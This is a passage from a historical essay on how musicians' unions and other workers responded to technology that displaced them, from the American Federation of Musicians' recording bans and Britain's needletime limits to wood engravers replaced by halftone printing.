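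It did put pressure on Weber, who could see that Petrillo might challenge him for the presidency. At the union's convention in June 1937 Weber praised the Chicago plan and got authority to act nationally. He then threatened a strike against every radio network and a halt to all recording unless the broadcasters negotiated, and they agreed to. After 14 weeks of talks the networks and their affiliated stations, which had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, agreed to spend another $2 million. In 1938 the independent stations agreed to spend 5.5 per cent of their 1937 advertising sales above $15,000, with the smallest stations exempt.

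These agreements dealt with displacement more directly than any others in this history. They required stations that used records to hire musicians, and the union won them without carrying out either of its threats. But they lasted only two years, because the Department of Justice advised that they were illegal and nobody renewed them in 1940. After that, the number of staff musicians fell even as the number of stations grew.

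### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

Petrillo replaced Weber in June 1940. By then musicians had lost in court and could no longer rely on the quotas. In late June 1942 he told the record companies that AFM members would stop making records for them after 1 August. Chung explains in *The Day the Music Stopped* that he made no demands because unions had promised not to strike during the war, and a refusal to record without demands might not be seen as a strike.

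Petrillo targeted the record companies to put pressure on radio stations, though the stations bought only one per cent of records. About 80 per cent went to homes and 19 per cent to jukeboxes. Most stations employed no musicians, so the union could not strike against them. It could strike against the companies that supplied their records, because those companies needed musicians. Petrillo did not expect the record companies themselves to employ many more musicians.

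The union still let members play live on the radio and in clubs, perform on film soundtracks, and make recordings for the armed forces on "V-Discs", which soldiers were supposed to destroy before coming home. Dooley Wilson could sing "As Time Goes By" in *Casablanca*, but no record company could record him singing it, so in 1943 the public bought reissues of 1931 recordings.

Companies had used the notice period to record day and night. Decca had Bing Crosby's "White Christmas" ready, and it topped the charts for 11 weeks. When new songs ran low, companies reissued old recordings. According to DownBeat (2022), Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All" sold fewer than 8,000 copies when he was unknown, but a million when Columbia reissued it.

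Some of the banned work also moved to other people or places. Singers did not belong to the AFM, so record companies backed them with choirs that imitated the missing instruments. Decca's president asked Petrillo whether this would break the ban, and Petrillo allowed it. After Crosby had a hit with a choir in the summer of 1943, Sinatra and others did the same. Petrillo then changed his mind and warned the leading singers that the union would remember what they had done, and they stopped. Companies also recorded harmonicas and ocarinas, which union rules did not cover, and a few musicians made records under invented names such as Peter Piper. Other records came in from Mexico and Cuba. The British MU helped the AFM by blocking record exports to the United States. None of these substitutes came close to replacing a dance band.

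The federal government tried several times to end the ban. The Department of Justice sought an injunction under antitrust law, but the courts refused because the ban was a labour dispute. The union then told the National War Labor Board, which handled wartime industrial disputes, that it was not one. A Senate committee questioned Petrillo in January 1943. In June 1944 the Board ordered the musicians back to work, and the union ignored it. On 4 October President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply. Petrillo had once promised to lift the ban if Roosevelt asked, but he refused because nearly all the companies had signed by then and he would not give the holdouts better terms. Roosevelt had already said he would not seize the industry, because the dispute was not seriously hindering the war effort.

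Public opinion was also against the union. In a Gallup poll at the end of the summer of 1942, 73 per cent wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo and 12 per cent did not. The broadcasters' trade association attacked him in speeches, pamphlets and cartoons, and most newspapers joined in, partly because many of them owned radio stations. Although the president opposed the union too, it won a payment on every record its members made. It had been less successful in 1930, when it collected three million signatures through the Music Defense League but theatres went on dismissing musicians.

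The union won because some companies could hold out longer than others. In February 1943 Petrillo finally named his terms, a fee on each record to be paid into a union fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund for people they had never employed. At first they lost little by refusing, since a wartime shortage of shellac, the resin in records, already limited what they could press. But Decca sold only records, and it settled on 8 September 1943, when it had nearly used up its stockpile. RCA Victor and Columbia held out longer because they belonged to the companies that owned the NBC and CBS radio networks, which gave them other income, and because they feared that the union would ask the networks for similar payments.

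RCA Victor and Columbia held out for another 14 months while the government released more shellac and Decca recorded almost all the new songs. Then the two companies began to lose artists. The violinist Jascha Heifetz ended a long exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, and the bandleader Tommy Dorsey was discussing a move. On 11 November 1944 RCA Victor and Columbia accepted the union's terms. Under their contracts, if the AFM ever struck against either company, that company's artists could record for companies outside the dispute, so it might lose them in a future strike.

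The contracts eventually covered about 600 companies. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, with 2.5 per cent charged on more expensive records. The union controlled the fund and could inspect the companies' books. Petrillo did not get payments from jukebox owners or radio stations. Stations did not pay indirectly either, because record prices did not rise.

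### The Lea Act and the Taft-Hartley Act

Petrillo could defy public opinion while he was dealing with companies that needed musicians, but Congress didn't need them. In July 1942, just before the recording ban, he ordered NBC to cancel a series of concerts by 160 boys and girls from a summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan. The union's contract with the network reserved its broadcasts for professionals. NBC used a studio orchestra instead and hired no extra musicians, so the union gained no jobs. The matter had died down by early 1944, when Petrillo boasted to union members that no school orchestra had played on the networks the year before and none would without the union's permission. The camp's founder, Joseph Maddy, sent the statement to the Senate.

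Other practices added to the anger. Stations that broadcast amateurs often had to hire "standby" musicians, who turned up but did not play, or pay a fee instead. At KSTP, a station in St. Paul, the union defied the War Labor Board's orders and struck for 11 months during the war to make management hire more musicians. The strike won the jobs but also made the union more enemies in Congress.

Congress responded with the Lea Act of April 1946, also called the Anti-Petrillo Act, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, to pay for work that nobody did, or to pay extra for using records. Petrillo tested the law by calling three musicians out on strike at a Chicago station, WAAF, when it refused to hire three more. The Supreme Court upheld the Act 5–3 in June 1947. The trial judge acquitted Petrillo the next year for lack of proof that he had coerced the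 station, but the union had already given up standby fees in radio, where the number of staff musicians fell substantially.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general law restricting unions, threatened the recording fund. It let employers pay into a welfare fund only if they and the union controlled it equally and the money went to the contributing companies' employees. The AFM ran its fund alone, and most of the musicians it hired with the money had never worked for a record company.

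Leiter believes that Petrillo might have kept everything he won if he had not interfered with schoolchildren's broadcasts. That seems right about the Lea Act, which began in the Senate as a mild bill about educational broadcasts, but less convincing about Taft-Hartley. Critics in Congress were also alarmed by the welfare fund that John L. Lewis had won for the coal miners, and feared that employers everywhere would face similar demands. The AFM replied that coal burns once but a record plays many times, so musicians, unlike miners, could put themselves out of work with what they produced. This distinction seems to have persuaded few people outside the union.

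### The ban of 1948 and the trust fund

The recording contracts ran out at the end of 1947, and on 1 January 1948 Petrillo again banned recording. He said, as he had the last time, that members would never go back, and the industry did not believe him. The large companies had stockpiled enough music for several years, except for new hit songs. More records came in from abroad, and more musicians recorded secretly under false names. The transcription companies, which made discs for radio, complained to the federal labour board that the ban was an illegal boycott, and Congress might have stepped in again.

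The record companies and the union settled on 14 December 1948. The companies would pay between 1 and 2.5 per cent of a record's retail price into a new Music Performance Trust Fund. An independent trustee, whom the companies chose, would spend the money on free public concerts and could hire musicians whether or not they belonged to the AFM. Because the concerts were for the public, the rule that payments could benefit only the companies' own employees did not apply. The union kept the payments but gave up control of the money. However, the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, was on good terms with the union and ran the new fund much like the old one. Pay for recording sessions stayed at its October 1946 level.

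### Whether the musicians won

Mars, a lawyer for the New York local, calls the first ban "an overwhelming success". Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022) presents it as a model for musicians who want more from streaming services, and reports that the fund was the country's largest employer of musicians for decades. But the media scholar Tim Anderson told Chung that Petrillo won only "temporarily" and that the musicians eventually lost the war over records. The ban looks more successful if judged by payments rather than jobs.

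The first fund collected more than $4.5 million and spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1950 on nearly 19,000 free performances in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals, or around $240 a performance. Mars says that 45,000 musicians received money, which would be about $100 each over three years.

| Income of American musicians | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre wages | 1929 | Nearly $1 million a week |
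| Theatre wages | 1950 | $7.1 million in the year |
| Radio, permanent staff | 1949 | $10.75 million in the year |
| Radio, single engagements | 1949 | About $7.6 million in the year |
| First recording fund | Spent 1947 to 1950 | $4.5 million in total |

Everything the first fund ever paid out would have covered less than five weeks of theatre wages in 1929. The money was welcome extra income for players who had other work, but no one could live on it.

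The old jobs did not return. In 1950 theatres of every kind, including opera houses, employed 4,085 musicians, almost exactly as many as in 1934. Only 458 theatres hired any, and 57 of those did so all year round. In 1949, 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM radio stations had steady musicians. The bans may even have reduced live work for big bands. Mars thinks the shortage of instrumental records helped singers displace the bands, and a singer with a small group needed far fewer players. The war and changing taste also contributed, so it is uncertain how much the ban was to blame.

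Some musicians gained in ways that Petrillo had not planned. More than a hundred small companies signed with the union while RCA Victor and Columbia were holding out. The famous bandleaders were under contract elsewhere, so some of these companies recorded Charlie Parker, Dizzy Gillespie and other inventors of bebop, a fast and difficult new style of jazz. The writer Marc Myers told Chung that these musicians might never have become known otherwise. DownBeat emphasizes the loss, since bebop took shape in 1942 and 1943, when almost nobody could record it.

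### The recording musicians' revolt

The musicians who made the records had the strongest complaint. Jay Berliner, a former officer of the Recording Musicians Association, argues in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) that the two bans kept recording musicians out of the studio for about a third of the 1940s, while the resulting royalties went to other people. Most of the recipients, he writes, played part-time and earned their living outside music. Berliner is a partisan, as is Mars on the other side, but the rules of the first fund support much of the complaint. The union gave each local $10.43 for every member in good standing, except that the three largest locals received only $2 for each member beyond the first 5,000. Locals therefore received money for their members whether or not those members had lost any work, and the formula favoured smaller places over New York, Chicago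 and Los Angeles, where musicians made most of the records.

Many big-city members believed that Petrillo used the money to win votes at the union's conventions. Leiter, writing in 1953, admired Petrillo's honesty and dismissed many of the accusations of favouritism as complaints from disgruntled members. By the mid-1950s both the fund and the resentment had grown. Berliner cites a December 1956 Reader's Digest article reporting that $2.08 million had gone to 179,000 people in one year, an average of $11.60 each.

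Petrillo also extended the principle to television, where it backfired. Under a 1951 deal, a producer had to put 5 per cent of a programme's budget into the trust fund before hiring any musicians, and pay again if the programme was repeated. By 1955, according to Berliner, 80 per cent of those programmes used recorded music from overseas libraries instead. Musicians whose films were shown on television were supposed to get $25 per film, but from 1955 that money too went to the fund.

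Los Angeles studio players led by the trumpeter Cecil Read sued the AFM for $15 million and founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. In July 1958 the guild replaced the AFM as the bargaining agent for television musicians. The guild gave up the 5 per cent payment, and in exchange producers guaranteed at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a programme. Petrillo left office that year, and in 1961 his successor, Herman Kenin, brought the rebels back by sending half of the record companies' trust-fund payments to the musicians who had played on the records, and by letting members in each field vote on their own contracts. The AFM also set up a pension plan for freelance musicians, and later settled the lawsuits for $3.5 million.

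By then little remained of Petrillo's original idea that the industry should pay for the jobs that records destroyed. After 1961, half the money was ordinary deferred pay for the people who made the recordings. The trust fund survived, and Mars reports that it still subsidises free concerts.

### The film actors' strike of 1960

Film actors faced the same problem when studios began selling old films to television. In the early 1950s the Screen Actors Guild (SAG), now part of the union SAG-AFTRA, had won payments for repeats of television programmes, but actors got nothing more when their cinema films were shown on television. The studios said they had already paid for the performances. Paramount alone sold its pre-1948 films to the talent agency MCA for about $50 million in 1958.

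SAG, under its president Ronald Reagan, struck the major studios on 7 March 1960, while Hollywood's writers were already on strike. Universal settled before the other large studios, as Decca had in 1943. The strike lasted about six weeks, compared with 27 months for the musicians' strike. Studios could keep selling old films to television during the strike, but they could not make new ones without actors, and cinemas needed new films every week.

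The agreement gave actors residuals on films that went into production from early 1960. Residuals are payments made each time a producer sells or reuses a performance. Actors received 6 per cent of the producer's television income after an allowance for distribution costs. In return, SAG dropped its claim to residuals on films from 1948 to 1959. For those films the studios instead made a single payment of about $2.25 million, which SAG used to start a pension and health plan. Actors got nothing for films made before August 1948.

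That compromise divided actors by age. Those with long careers ahead of them gained a pension and an income from every later film. Stars of the 1930s and 1940s got no residuals for their older films, which filled the television schedules, and some resented the deal for the rest of their lives. Two decades later, Mickey Rooney sued the studios over his older films and lost.

The actors avoided the musicians' worst quarrel because the residuals went to the people on the screen. They also avoided the composers' fixed price, since their residuals were a percentage of what television paid for films and rose with it. The fee Congress had set in 1909 for recording a song was still two cents a copy.

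## The British Musicians' Union against records, library music and synthesizers

American musicians had no legal claim on radio stations that played their records, so the AFM's main tactic was to stop recording. British musicians had no direct claim either, but from 1933 British record companies did. Those companies depended on musicians, and for about forty years after the Second World War the MU used that dependence to limit how many records the BBC could broadcast.

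The union came to this strategy after an earlier one had failed. When sound film arrived, its journal assured members that the public would tire of mechanical music and go back to cinemas with orchestras. *Musicians as Workers* (Cloonan, 2014) reports that the union's membership fell from just over 20,000 in 1928 to 6,740 in 1936. According to *Players' work time* (Williamson and Cloonan, 2016), a history of the union, it learned from this that opposition alone was unlikely to work. Afterwards it tried to control new technology, or to claim part of the profits, while finding as much live work as it could. Two union officials whom Williamson and Cloonan interviewed in 2014 both brought up the response to sound film, unprompted, as something the union should not repeat.

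### How needletime worked

In 1933 the Gramophone Company, part of EMI, sued Carwardine's café in Bristol for playing its records to customers without permission. The company won that August, establishing that anyone who played a record in public had to pay the recording's copyright holder. The following May the record companies, in effect EMI and Decca, set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to sell licences. Performers had no legal right to this income, which belonged to the companies, but PPL agreed to voluntarily pay them a fifth of its net income.

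The BBC, then Britain's only broadcaster, had played records under informal arrangements. It now needed a licence from PPL, which could limit the hours of records the BBC played each week. The permitted hours became known as needletime. *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) pieces together the hours and fees from BBC files.

| Agreement | Records the BBC could broadcast each week | Yearly fee |
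|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 14 hours on each station | £20,000 |
| 1941 | 21 hours on each station | £40,000 |
| 1947 | 30 hours, falling to 22 by the third year | £65,000 |
| 1952 | 22 hours across three national networks | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 hours across the national networks | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 hours across the national networks | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 hours across Radios 1 to 4 | £1.12 million |
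| 1981, final year | 162 hours across the national networks | £5 million |

Each of the BBC's national networks could play records for an average of about seven hours a week in 1952 and about forty in the mid-1980s. Regional stations, television and overseas services had separate allowances. The rules were very detailed. In 1972, for example, if rain washed out one day of a cricket Test match, the BBC could fill the gap with records without using up any of its allowance, but not for a second day.

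The BBC's allowance of airtime for records fell after the war because the union had made an agreement with PPL before the BBC came to negotiate. In that 1946 agreement, which the union and PPL announced the next year to the BBC's consternation, PPL promised to reduce the BBC's hours progressively and to pay the union part of its licence income. PPL also promised to attach conditions to licences for public places so that records would not displace musicians.

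PPL's members had their own reason to agree, since they thought people would not buy records they could hear for free. The 1935 agreement had let the BBC play a new record only once a day in its first week on sale. But by 1950 PPL was saying that fewer hours on the radio would harm sales, and by the 1970s its member companies were employing people to persuade the BBC to play the same records whose use PPL was restricting. In 1974 the head of Radios 1 and 2 complained that the BBC was in effect paying £5 a time to advertise the companies' records.

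After that, the limits stayed in place mainly because the companies feared a recording strike like the AFM's. PPL told a government minister in 1970 that a strike would put £5 million of exports at risk. The BBC's head of copyright concluded in 1971 that the union was behind the restrictions that PPL imposed. Neither PPL nor the BBC wanted to test the strike threat, though Cloonan doubts that the union could have carried it out. Britain has never had an all-out musicians' strike, and most of the union's members were freelances who rarely saw a union official at work.

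The BBC was also a sympathetic opponent. It was the country's largest employer of musicians and felt responsible for the profession. In October 1967 its director of radio, Frank Gillard, wrote to the union that excessive use of records injured musicians and "must be resisted". Few of the American theatre owners or record companies that the AFM faced would have been as sympathetic.

### The jobs it preserved

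The BBC could not fill its schedules with records, so it used musicians. In the early days of Radio 1, the pop station it opened in 1967, BBC dance orchestras performed covers of current hits in the studio. The disc jockey Kenny Everett joked about an imaginary act called "Albert Scorn and the Strumalongs" performing "Strawberry Fields Forever". The BBC also brought in groups to record new versions of their own songs, which led to the Beatles' BBC recordings and the sessions for John Peel's programmes. Even Johnny Beerling, a former head of Radio 1 who thought needletime "barmy", conceded that this effect was not always bad.

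The union won concessions for musicians each time it let broadcasters play records for more hours. In 1964 it accepted 47 more hours of records a week, and the BBC set up a training orchestra of about 65 young players, which lasted from 1966 to 1977. In 1978 and 1981 the BBC guaranteed to spend set amounts on live musicians. When commercial radio began in 1973, the new stations could use records for half their airtime but had to spend at least 3 per cent of their advertising receipts on live music. PPL also required large venues where people danced to records to employ musicians.

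The needletime limits also protected strikers. In 1980 the BBC planned to close five of its eleven orchestras, and its musicians went on strike. PPL told the BBC that it would not increase needletime to let records replace the missing players. The BBC kept three of the five orchestras and improved the payments to musicians it made redundant.

Nobody has measured how many jobs needletime saved. John Morton, the union's general secretary from 1971 to 1990, told Cloonan there was "absolutely no doubt" that extra hours of records destroyed employment. Other former officials remembered plenty of session work in London, but they and Morton were describing their own achievement. Cloonan points out that almost everyone accepted without any research that playing records on the radio caused unemployment. Still, the BBC would probably have cut the orchestra jobs sooner if it could have replaced the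 players with records.

Classical players received a disproportionate share of the benefits. Both the BBC and the union thought of musicians mainly as orchestral players, who make up only about a tenth of the union's members today. In 1964, when the Beatles were creating work for live groups in pubs and clubs across the country, the BBC and the union issued a joint statement that expressed concern about shrinking employment for musicians and proposed more orchestras as the main remedy.

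The union spent its licence money according to the same priorities. Under the 1946 agreement, PPL paid the union 12.5 per cent of its net income on behalf of session players, the mostly unnamed musicians on the records. Instead of passing the money on to them, the union spent it on concerts and its "Keep Music Live" campaign, and lent some to the London Symphony Orchestra and Ronnie Scott's jazz club when they were short of cash. PPL barred the union from spending the money on strikes against PPL's members. The American trust fund had caused a revolt by giving recording musicians' royalties to others, but the British arrangement lasted until 1988, perhaps because hardly anyone had noted who played on what, so musicians could not easily show what they were owed.

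### Pirate radio and the end of the limits

Because of this, listeners heard fewer of the records they liked. From 1964, Radio Caroline and other stations on ships off the coast gave them an alternative, playing pop all day without PPL licences. This was a form of leakage, in which banned work moves to other places, to non-members or into secret sessions, but here the audience moved as well. Parliament outlawed supplying the ships in 1967, and Radio 1, which replaced them, played far fewer records than listeners had got used to. Its disc jockeys talked to fill the time, and listeners complained about that too.

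Musicians were turning against the limits as well. Groups that wrote and recorded their own songs wanted the BBC to play their records, since airplay brought sales and songwriting royalties. Cloonan describes a generational conflict in which many younger players joined the union only because they had to join to appear on television. But union officials held firm. Harry Francis, running for general secretary in 1970, said he would allow no needletime at all.

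Commercial broadcasters ended the system. They did not share the BBC's sense of duty to musicians, and from 1980 they challenged PPL's charges before a tribunal. Cloonan also attributes the system's end partly to the free-market governments that followed Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979. In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which investigated restraints on competition, recommended ending the limits on hours and the rule that made venues hire musicians, and the government accepted. Broadcasters still had to pay for records, but PPL could no longer restrict how many they played. Dennis Scard, Morton's successor, said the union's influence "went right down the pan".

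The companies kept their income, but the union lost its veto. American composers had similarly gained a payment in 1909 but lost the power to refuse. Williamson notes in *The British Musicians' Union, Musical Labour and Copyright in the UK* that the union and the record companies often campaigned together on copyright, the union to protect jobs and the companies to make money. Their alliance lasted only while limiting the use of records served both purposes.

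Needletime was the longest delay that any campaign in this history won. It lasted so long because the law let companies refuse licences, and the union could hurt those companies. Some historians see it as fifty years of obstruction, and Cloonan grants that until well into the 1960s the union was often intransigent and "almost entirely self-interested".

### The embargo on library music

Library music is stock music that publishers record in advance and license for repeated use in film and television. Needletime limits did not cover it, and from the late 1950s television needed a lot of it. The union's papers, now at the University of Stirling, document its response, and *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) uses them to reconstruct the dispute. The papers include records from more than 70 branches, according to the university's *Musicians' Union Archive* page.

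The union objected that producers could use a library track repeatedly instead of holding a recording session each time. Programmes such as *Hancock's Half Hour* had a specially recorded signature tune but took other music from a library, and the union thought its members should have recorded all of it. At first it tried to regulate the work by letting musicians record for approved publishers if a written contract stated what the music was for, and by forbidding them to record incomplete pieces. These rules prohibited much of what made library music useful, because publishers wanted short fragments that editors could use for anything.

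In November 1962 the union's Executive Committee ended its agreements with the publishers, and in October 1965 it announced a "total embargo". Members who broke it could be fined, suspended for a year or expelled. The embargo also covered composers and arrangers who had their work recorded on the Continent.

Publishers had been recording abroad since the 1950s, partly to avoid the union's rules and partly because it was cheaper. Ernst Roth, managing director of Boosey & Hawkes, called British musicians' fees "monstrously exaggerated". After the embargo, many library albums were recorded in Cologne, Munich, Brussels, Holland or Switzerland. In August 1965 the Daily Mail reported that German musicians in Stuttgart had recorded the music for the BBC's television news, and that themes for other British programmes came from Paris and Amsterdam.

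The union asked for help from the International Federation of Musicians, and Morton became the federation's president in 1973. That year the federation's congress warned of "great dangers" in library music, but left each union free to either refuse to record it or make agreements about its use. Foreign players could therefore go on taking the work, and British producers could still buy the recordings because the embargo restricted only MU members. Needletime had been much harder to evade because it applied to nearly every record released in Britain, whoever had played on it.

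Other sessions took place secretly in London. The composer Alan Hawkshaw remembered recording in the basement studio of KPM, a leading library publisher, under threat of a visit from Don Smith. Smith was the union's sessions organiser, and musicians called him "Dr. Death". When he appeared, they made up an explanation on the spot.

Smith depended on informers, and few people wanted to report their colleagues. In October 1968 a string player named J. Glazier wrote to the union about a suspicious session led by the composer Johnny Hawksworth, in which about 28 musicians had recorded short untitled pieces labelled A to K. The union found that the music was for a science-fiction film, *Zeta One*, and so was allowed. Hawksworth then began telephoning the union before his sessions to invite its officials to attend. He appeared on at least five library albums the year he wrote the film's music.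 Nobody can say how common secret recording was, because members avoided leaving evidence and the London branch kept patchy records.

### London members against the embargo

The publishers and most of their clients were in London, so London musicians lost most of the work. Their branch asked whether making library music would "create more sessions than it destroyed". The Executive Committee's case depended on the answer being no, which was plausible only if a shortage of library music would have made producers hire players. There was no shortage, because publishers could record on the Continent. Refusing a session in London therefore sent the fee to somebody in Cologne and saved no other musician's job.

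In May 1971 members petitioned for new agreements with publishers. Morton, newly in office, was "most reluctant" to give up the struggle, though one committee member thought it had gone on far too long. Talks with publishers that year and the next made no progress, because the union would let its members make library music only if publishers restricted its use, and publishers made their money from the widest possible use. In 1975 the committee said there was no fortune to be made from the work anyway.

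The committee had meanwhile made exceptions for television companies, which could record libraries of their own. In June 1975 it also let ATV Music, a broadcaster's publishing arm, record in Britain and license the results to others. ATV accepted limits that the publishers had refused, such as a ban on using the tracks to replace musicians in theatres or in feature films for the cinema. ATV's head of music also chaired the union's Executive Committee, which may have helped the company get the agreement. In January 1976 the Central London branch voted 85 to 1 that every publisher should have the same terms.

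The deal that ended the embargo came through Robin Phillips, who had run KPM's library before moving to ATV Music in 1977 and founding a new library there, Bruton Music. He used the ATV agreement as a precedent. On 1 July 1978 the union signed with Bruton, KPM and Themes International, and by the autumn it had agreements with ten companies for a trial year. Musicians would receive £35 for a three-hour session, in which a publisher could record up to 20 minutes of music, and £4.50 for each extra quarter of an hour. Some of the ATV agreement's limits on use may have carried over, because Phillips was seeking similar terms, but Roy reports only the rates.

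British players regained work in library music just as home studios and synthesizers were beginning to replace orchestras there. Roy concludes that the agreement came too late for many members. The embargo had lasted 13 years, or nearly 16 counting from 1962, and there is no sign that it reduced the amount of library music on British television.

### The Mellotron and the motion of 1982

The union's objection to the Mellotron, a keyboard that plays taped notes, is much less well documented. MusicRadar reports that the union tried to stop the instrument's use in the 1960s because it could imitate strings, and TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026) mentions fears for session string players. Neither gives a source or describes what the union did. The worry would fit the union's view of library music, since a Mellotron is in effect a small library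 of recorded notes that anyone can reuse without hiring the players again. This makes the story believable, but it isn't evidence of a ban.

The much better known motion against synthesizers and drum machines followed Barry Manilow's tour. The union's Central London branch passed it on 23 May 1982. According to the writer Dylan Jones, quoted by MusicRadar, members were thinking particularly of West End theatres and imagined orchestra pits full of "technicians". The motion fits with the branch's vote for library sessions six years earlier, since both would have brought its session players more bookings.

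The motion never became national policy. Cloonan, who knows the union's archive well, writes that members discussed opposing the synthesizer at one branch meeting and that this "was never official policy". He was correcting another historian, Richard Witts, who had written that the union opposed the instrument. Duxson agrees with Cloonan and adds that the Executive Committee passed a "much more nuanced" resolution that November.

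MusicRadar cites the website of Cloonan's research project for the same events but calls the November resolution a ban, probably by mistake. The ban's supposed end in 1997 may be a confused memory of the admission of disc jockeys as members, which MusicRadar dates to the same year. Part of the confusion also comes from the branch's importance, since between a third and a half of the union's members lived in London. Reporters who called them "loonies" had little reason to ask whether a London branch could make policy for the whole union, which was the job of the Executive Committee and the delegates' conference.

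The distinction matters because people now cite 1982 in arguments about AI, often as an example of a union making itself ridiculous. TechRadar correctly recalls that some members wanted a ban, and argues that generative AI differs from the synthesizer because companies use it to flood streaming services with whole songs.

### What the union wanted from synthesizer players

Since the war the union had recruited anyone who earned money from playing music, regardless of skill or instrument, so synthesizer players could join. A national ban on synthesizers would have protected some members by forbidding others to work.

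Morton explained the union's position more fully in One Two Testing's *Gig Tactics* (1985). If Frank Sinatra came to the Albert Hall with three synthesizers, he said, the union would hear many complaints from the musicians who had played for Sinatra the last time, but those complaints would not "represent a policy on synthesisers". The union cared about the number of people on the job. If an engagement was worth ten players, it wanted ten players, and it would have said the same about an organ.

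On that basis, Morton thought groups could use synthesizers as they liked, and he had never heard anyone object to a musician building a string quartet on a Fairlight, an early computer instrument. But an arranger who hired two string players and filled in the rest with a synthesizer, clearly to avoid paying a full section, might be in trouble. The interviewer noticed that nobody seemed to have written this distinction down. It would have been hard to enforce because it depended on the arranger's intention, so the same notes on the same machine could be acceptable on one record and not on another. Morton expected drummers to learn to program drum machines, and thought the union had a duty to look after members during the change.

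The union had more leverage when a show needed its cooperation. It reportedly told the skater Robin Cousins to use an orchestra instead of a tape for a touring ice show. Cousins refused, and the show did not go ahead. Morton said the union would probably have settled for a band at the interval or the opening and a newly made tape, which the skaters Torvill and Dean had agreed to for a similar show. Cousins's tape was easier to object to because it copied commercial records. The union could not have withheld anything needed by a producer with a synthesizer and a few willing players.

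Theatre musicians' fears were reasonable. In 2014 the National Theatre ended the contracts of five musicians in *War Horse* and replaced them with recorded music. The union again fought the use of recordings.

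## Engravers, illustrators and silent-film actors, who were displaced with little organised resistance

The musicians' unions could at least threaten to stop their members from recording. French painters in the 1860s, wood engravers in the 1890s and silent-film actors around 1930 made no comparable threat. The painters and engravers objected to photography in manifestos and magazine articles, which picture buyers could ignore.

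### Photography in the French courts

In 1862 a group of French painters signed a manifesto rejecting "any assimilation of photography with art". The signers included Ingres, then in his eighties, according to The Moscow Times' *Origins of the Nude Photo Uncovered in Paris Exhibit*. French photographers were in court at the time over whether photography was art.

A 1793 law let French authors control the reproduction of their writings, engravings and other products of the mind in the fine arts. The law predated photography by almost half a century, so photographers could claim its protection only if judges accepted that a photograph was such a product. In 1861 the portrait photographers Mayer and Pierson sued three competitors who had copied and sold their portraits of the statesmen Cavour of Italy and Palmerston of Britain. They lost in the Paris criminal court but won on appeal (forum.lu,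 2011). Their lawyer rested the case on whether photography was an art. The judges held that a photograph could, to some extent, be a product of the mind, because the photographer chose the viewpoint, light, pose and costumes. The ruling let photographers control copies of their pictures and earn money from them. Napoleon Sarony won similar recognition for American photographers in the 1880s.

The painters lost the argument, but winning it would have brought back few, if any, commissions, because people who sat for a photographer wanted a likeness, whatever a court called it. Without copyright, the three competitors could also have kept selling copies of Mayer and Pierson's portraits, which would have made photographs cheaper.

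Many artists who disparaged photography in public used it in the studio, because a photograph cost less than a live model and could show a pose that nobody could hold for more than a few minutes. Gustave Courbet worked with the photographer Julien Vallou de Villeneuve, and a nude study that Vallou made in 1853 resembles a figure in Courbet's *Bathers* of the same year. The sculptor Rodin collected photographs of hands, elbows and knees. Some of the painters whom photography threatened may have started making a living from it. In 1859 Baudelaire dismissed photography as the refuge of failed painters who were too untalented or too lazy to finish their studies.

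### What wood engravers did

Wood engravers were more exposed than painters because their whole job was to reproduce other people's pictures. The historian Stephen Rice writes in Commonplace's *Photography in Engraving on Wood* that almost any illustration in a book or magazine published before 1885 is likely to be a wood engraving. Wood engravings were so common because printers could print them alongside text on one press, whereas lithographs and metal engravings needed a press of their own. The engraver cut away the parts of a boxwood block that should print white, leaving the rest level with the metal type.

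Wood engravers turned the greys of a drawing or painting into patterns of fine lines and dots. Wagner's *Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine* (1995) describes how they learned this skill and what became of them. The United States had about 400 wood engravers in 1870, and the number grew quickly. Boys usually served apprenticeships of four to seven years. Hiram Merrill, a wheelwright's son who wanted to be a painter, started in a Boston shop in 1882 at two dollars a week because he had heard that engraving paid well. The best engravers earned about $40 a week in the 1880s. Shops did not take young women as apprentices, so hundreds learned at schools such as Cooper Union in New York, and most of them worked freelance at home.

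Merrill later worked for Harper's in New York. When its weekly magazine needed a large picture in a hurry, the director had the block split into eight or more pieces and gave each to a different engraver to finish overnight.

Photography at first helped engravers. From the 1850s a photograph of the artist's picture could be printed directly onto the block, and by the mid-1870s the art editor of Scribner's Monthly, a leading illustrated magazine, was doing this regularly. Draughtsmen were no longer needed to copy pictures onto blocks by hand. Engravers had previously destroyed the drawing as they cut it, but could now keep the original beside them as a guide.

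### How halftone removed the engraver

Printers next used photography to make the raised printing surface itself. By the 1870s they could do this for line drawings, producing what were called line blocks. In the 1880s halftone did the same for photographs, paintings and other pictures with shades of grey. A publisher could now print any picture beside type without an engraver.

Publishers adopted halftone plates in large numbers once the plates became cheap and reliable. In 1893 a magazine could buy a halftone for less than $20, while a full-page wood engraving cost $300. Even at half price, the engraving would have cost more than seven times as much. American illustrated magazines were in a price war, which made the saving hard to refuse. By 1894 Harper's had dismissed about half its engravers. Readers complained that halftones looked dull and grey, and engravers agreed, but publishers kept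 buying them.

British publishers made the change at about the same time. Charles Booth, who surveyed working life in London, wrote that no occupation had suffered more from new inventions than wood engraving. COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes* reports that engraving firms went bankrupt, and that the engraver Clemence Housman lost her job with a firm that still owed her a hundred pounds in wages. A magazine had already illustrated her story "The Were-Wolf" with halftones. She found work with publishers of fine books, helped by her great skill and by her brother Laurence, who designed for them.

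### W. J. Linton's defence of the craft

The best-known defender of wood engraving, William James Linton, spent more effort attacking other engravers than attacking the machine. He had moved from London to New York in 1866, partly out of disappointment with large engraving firms that divided up the work for speed. By the early 1870s he was the most admired engraver in America. He built his pictures mainly from white lines, which the engraver had to design because they were not in the original drawing.

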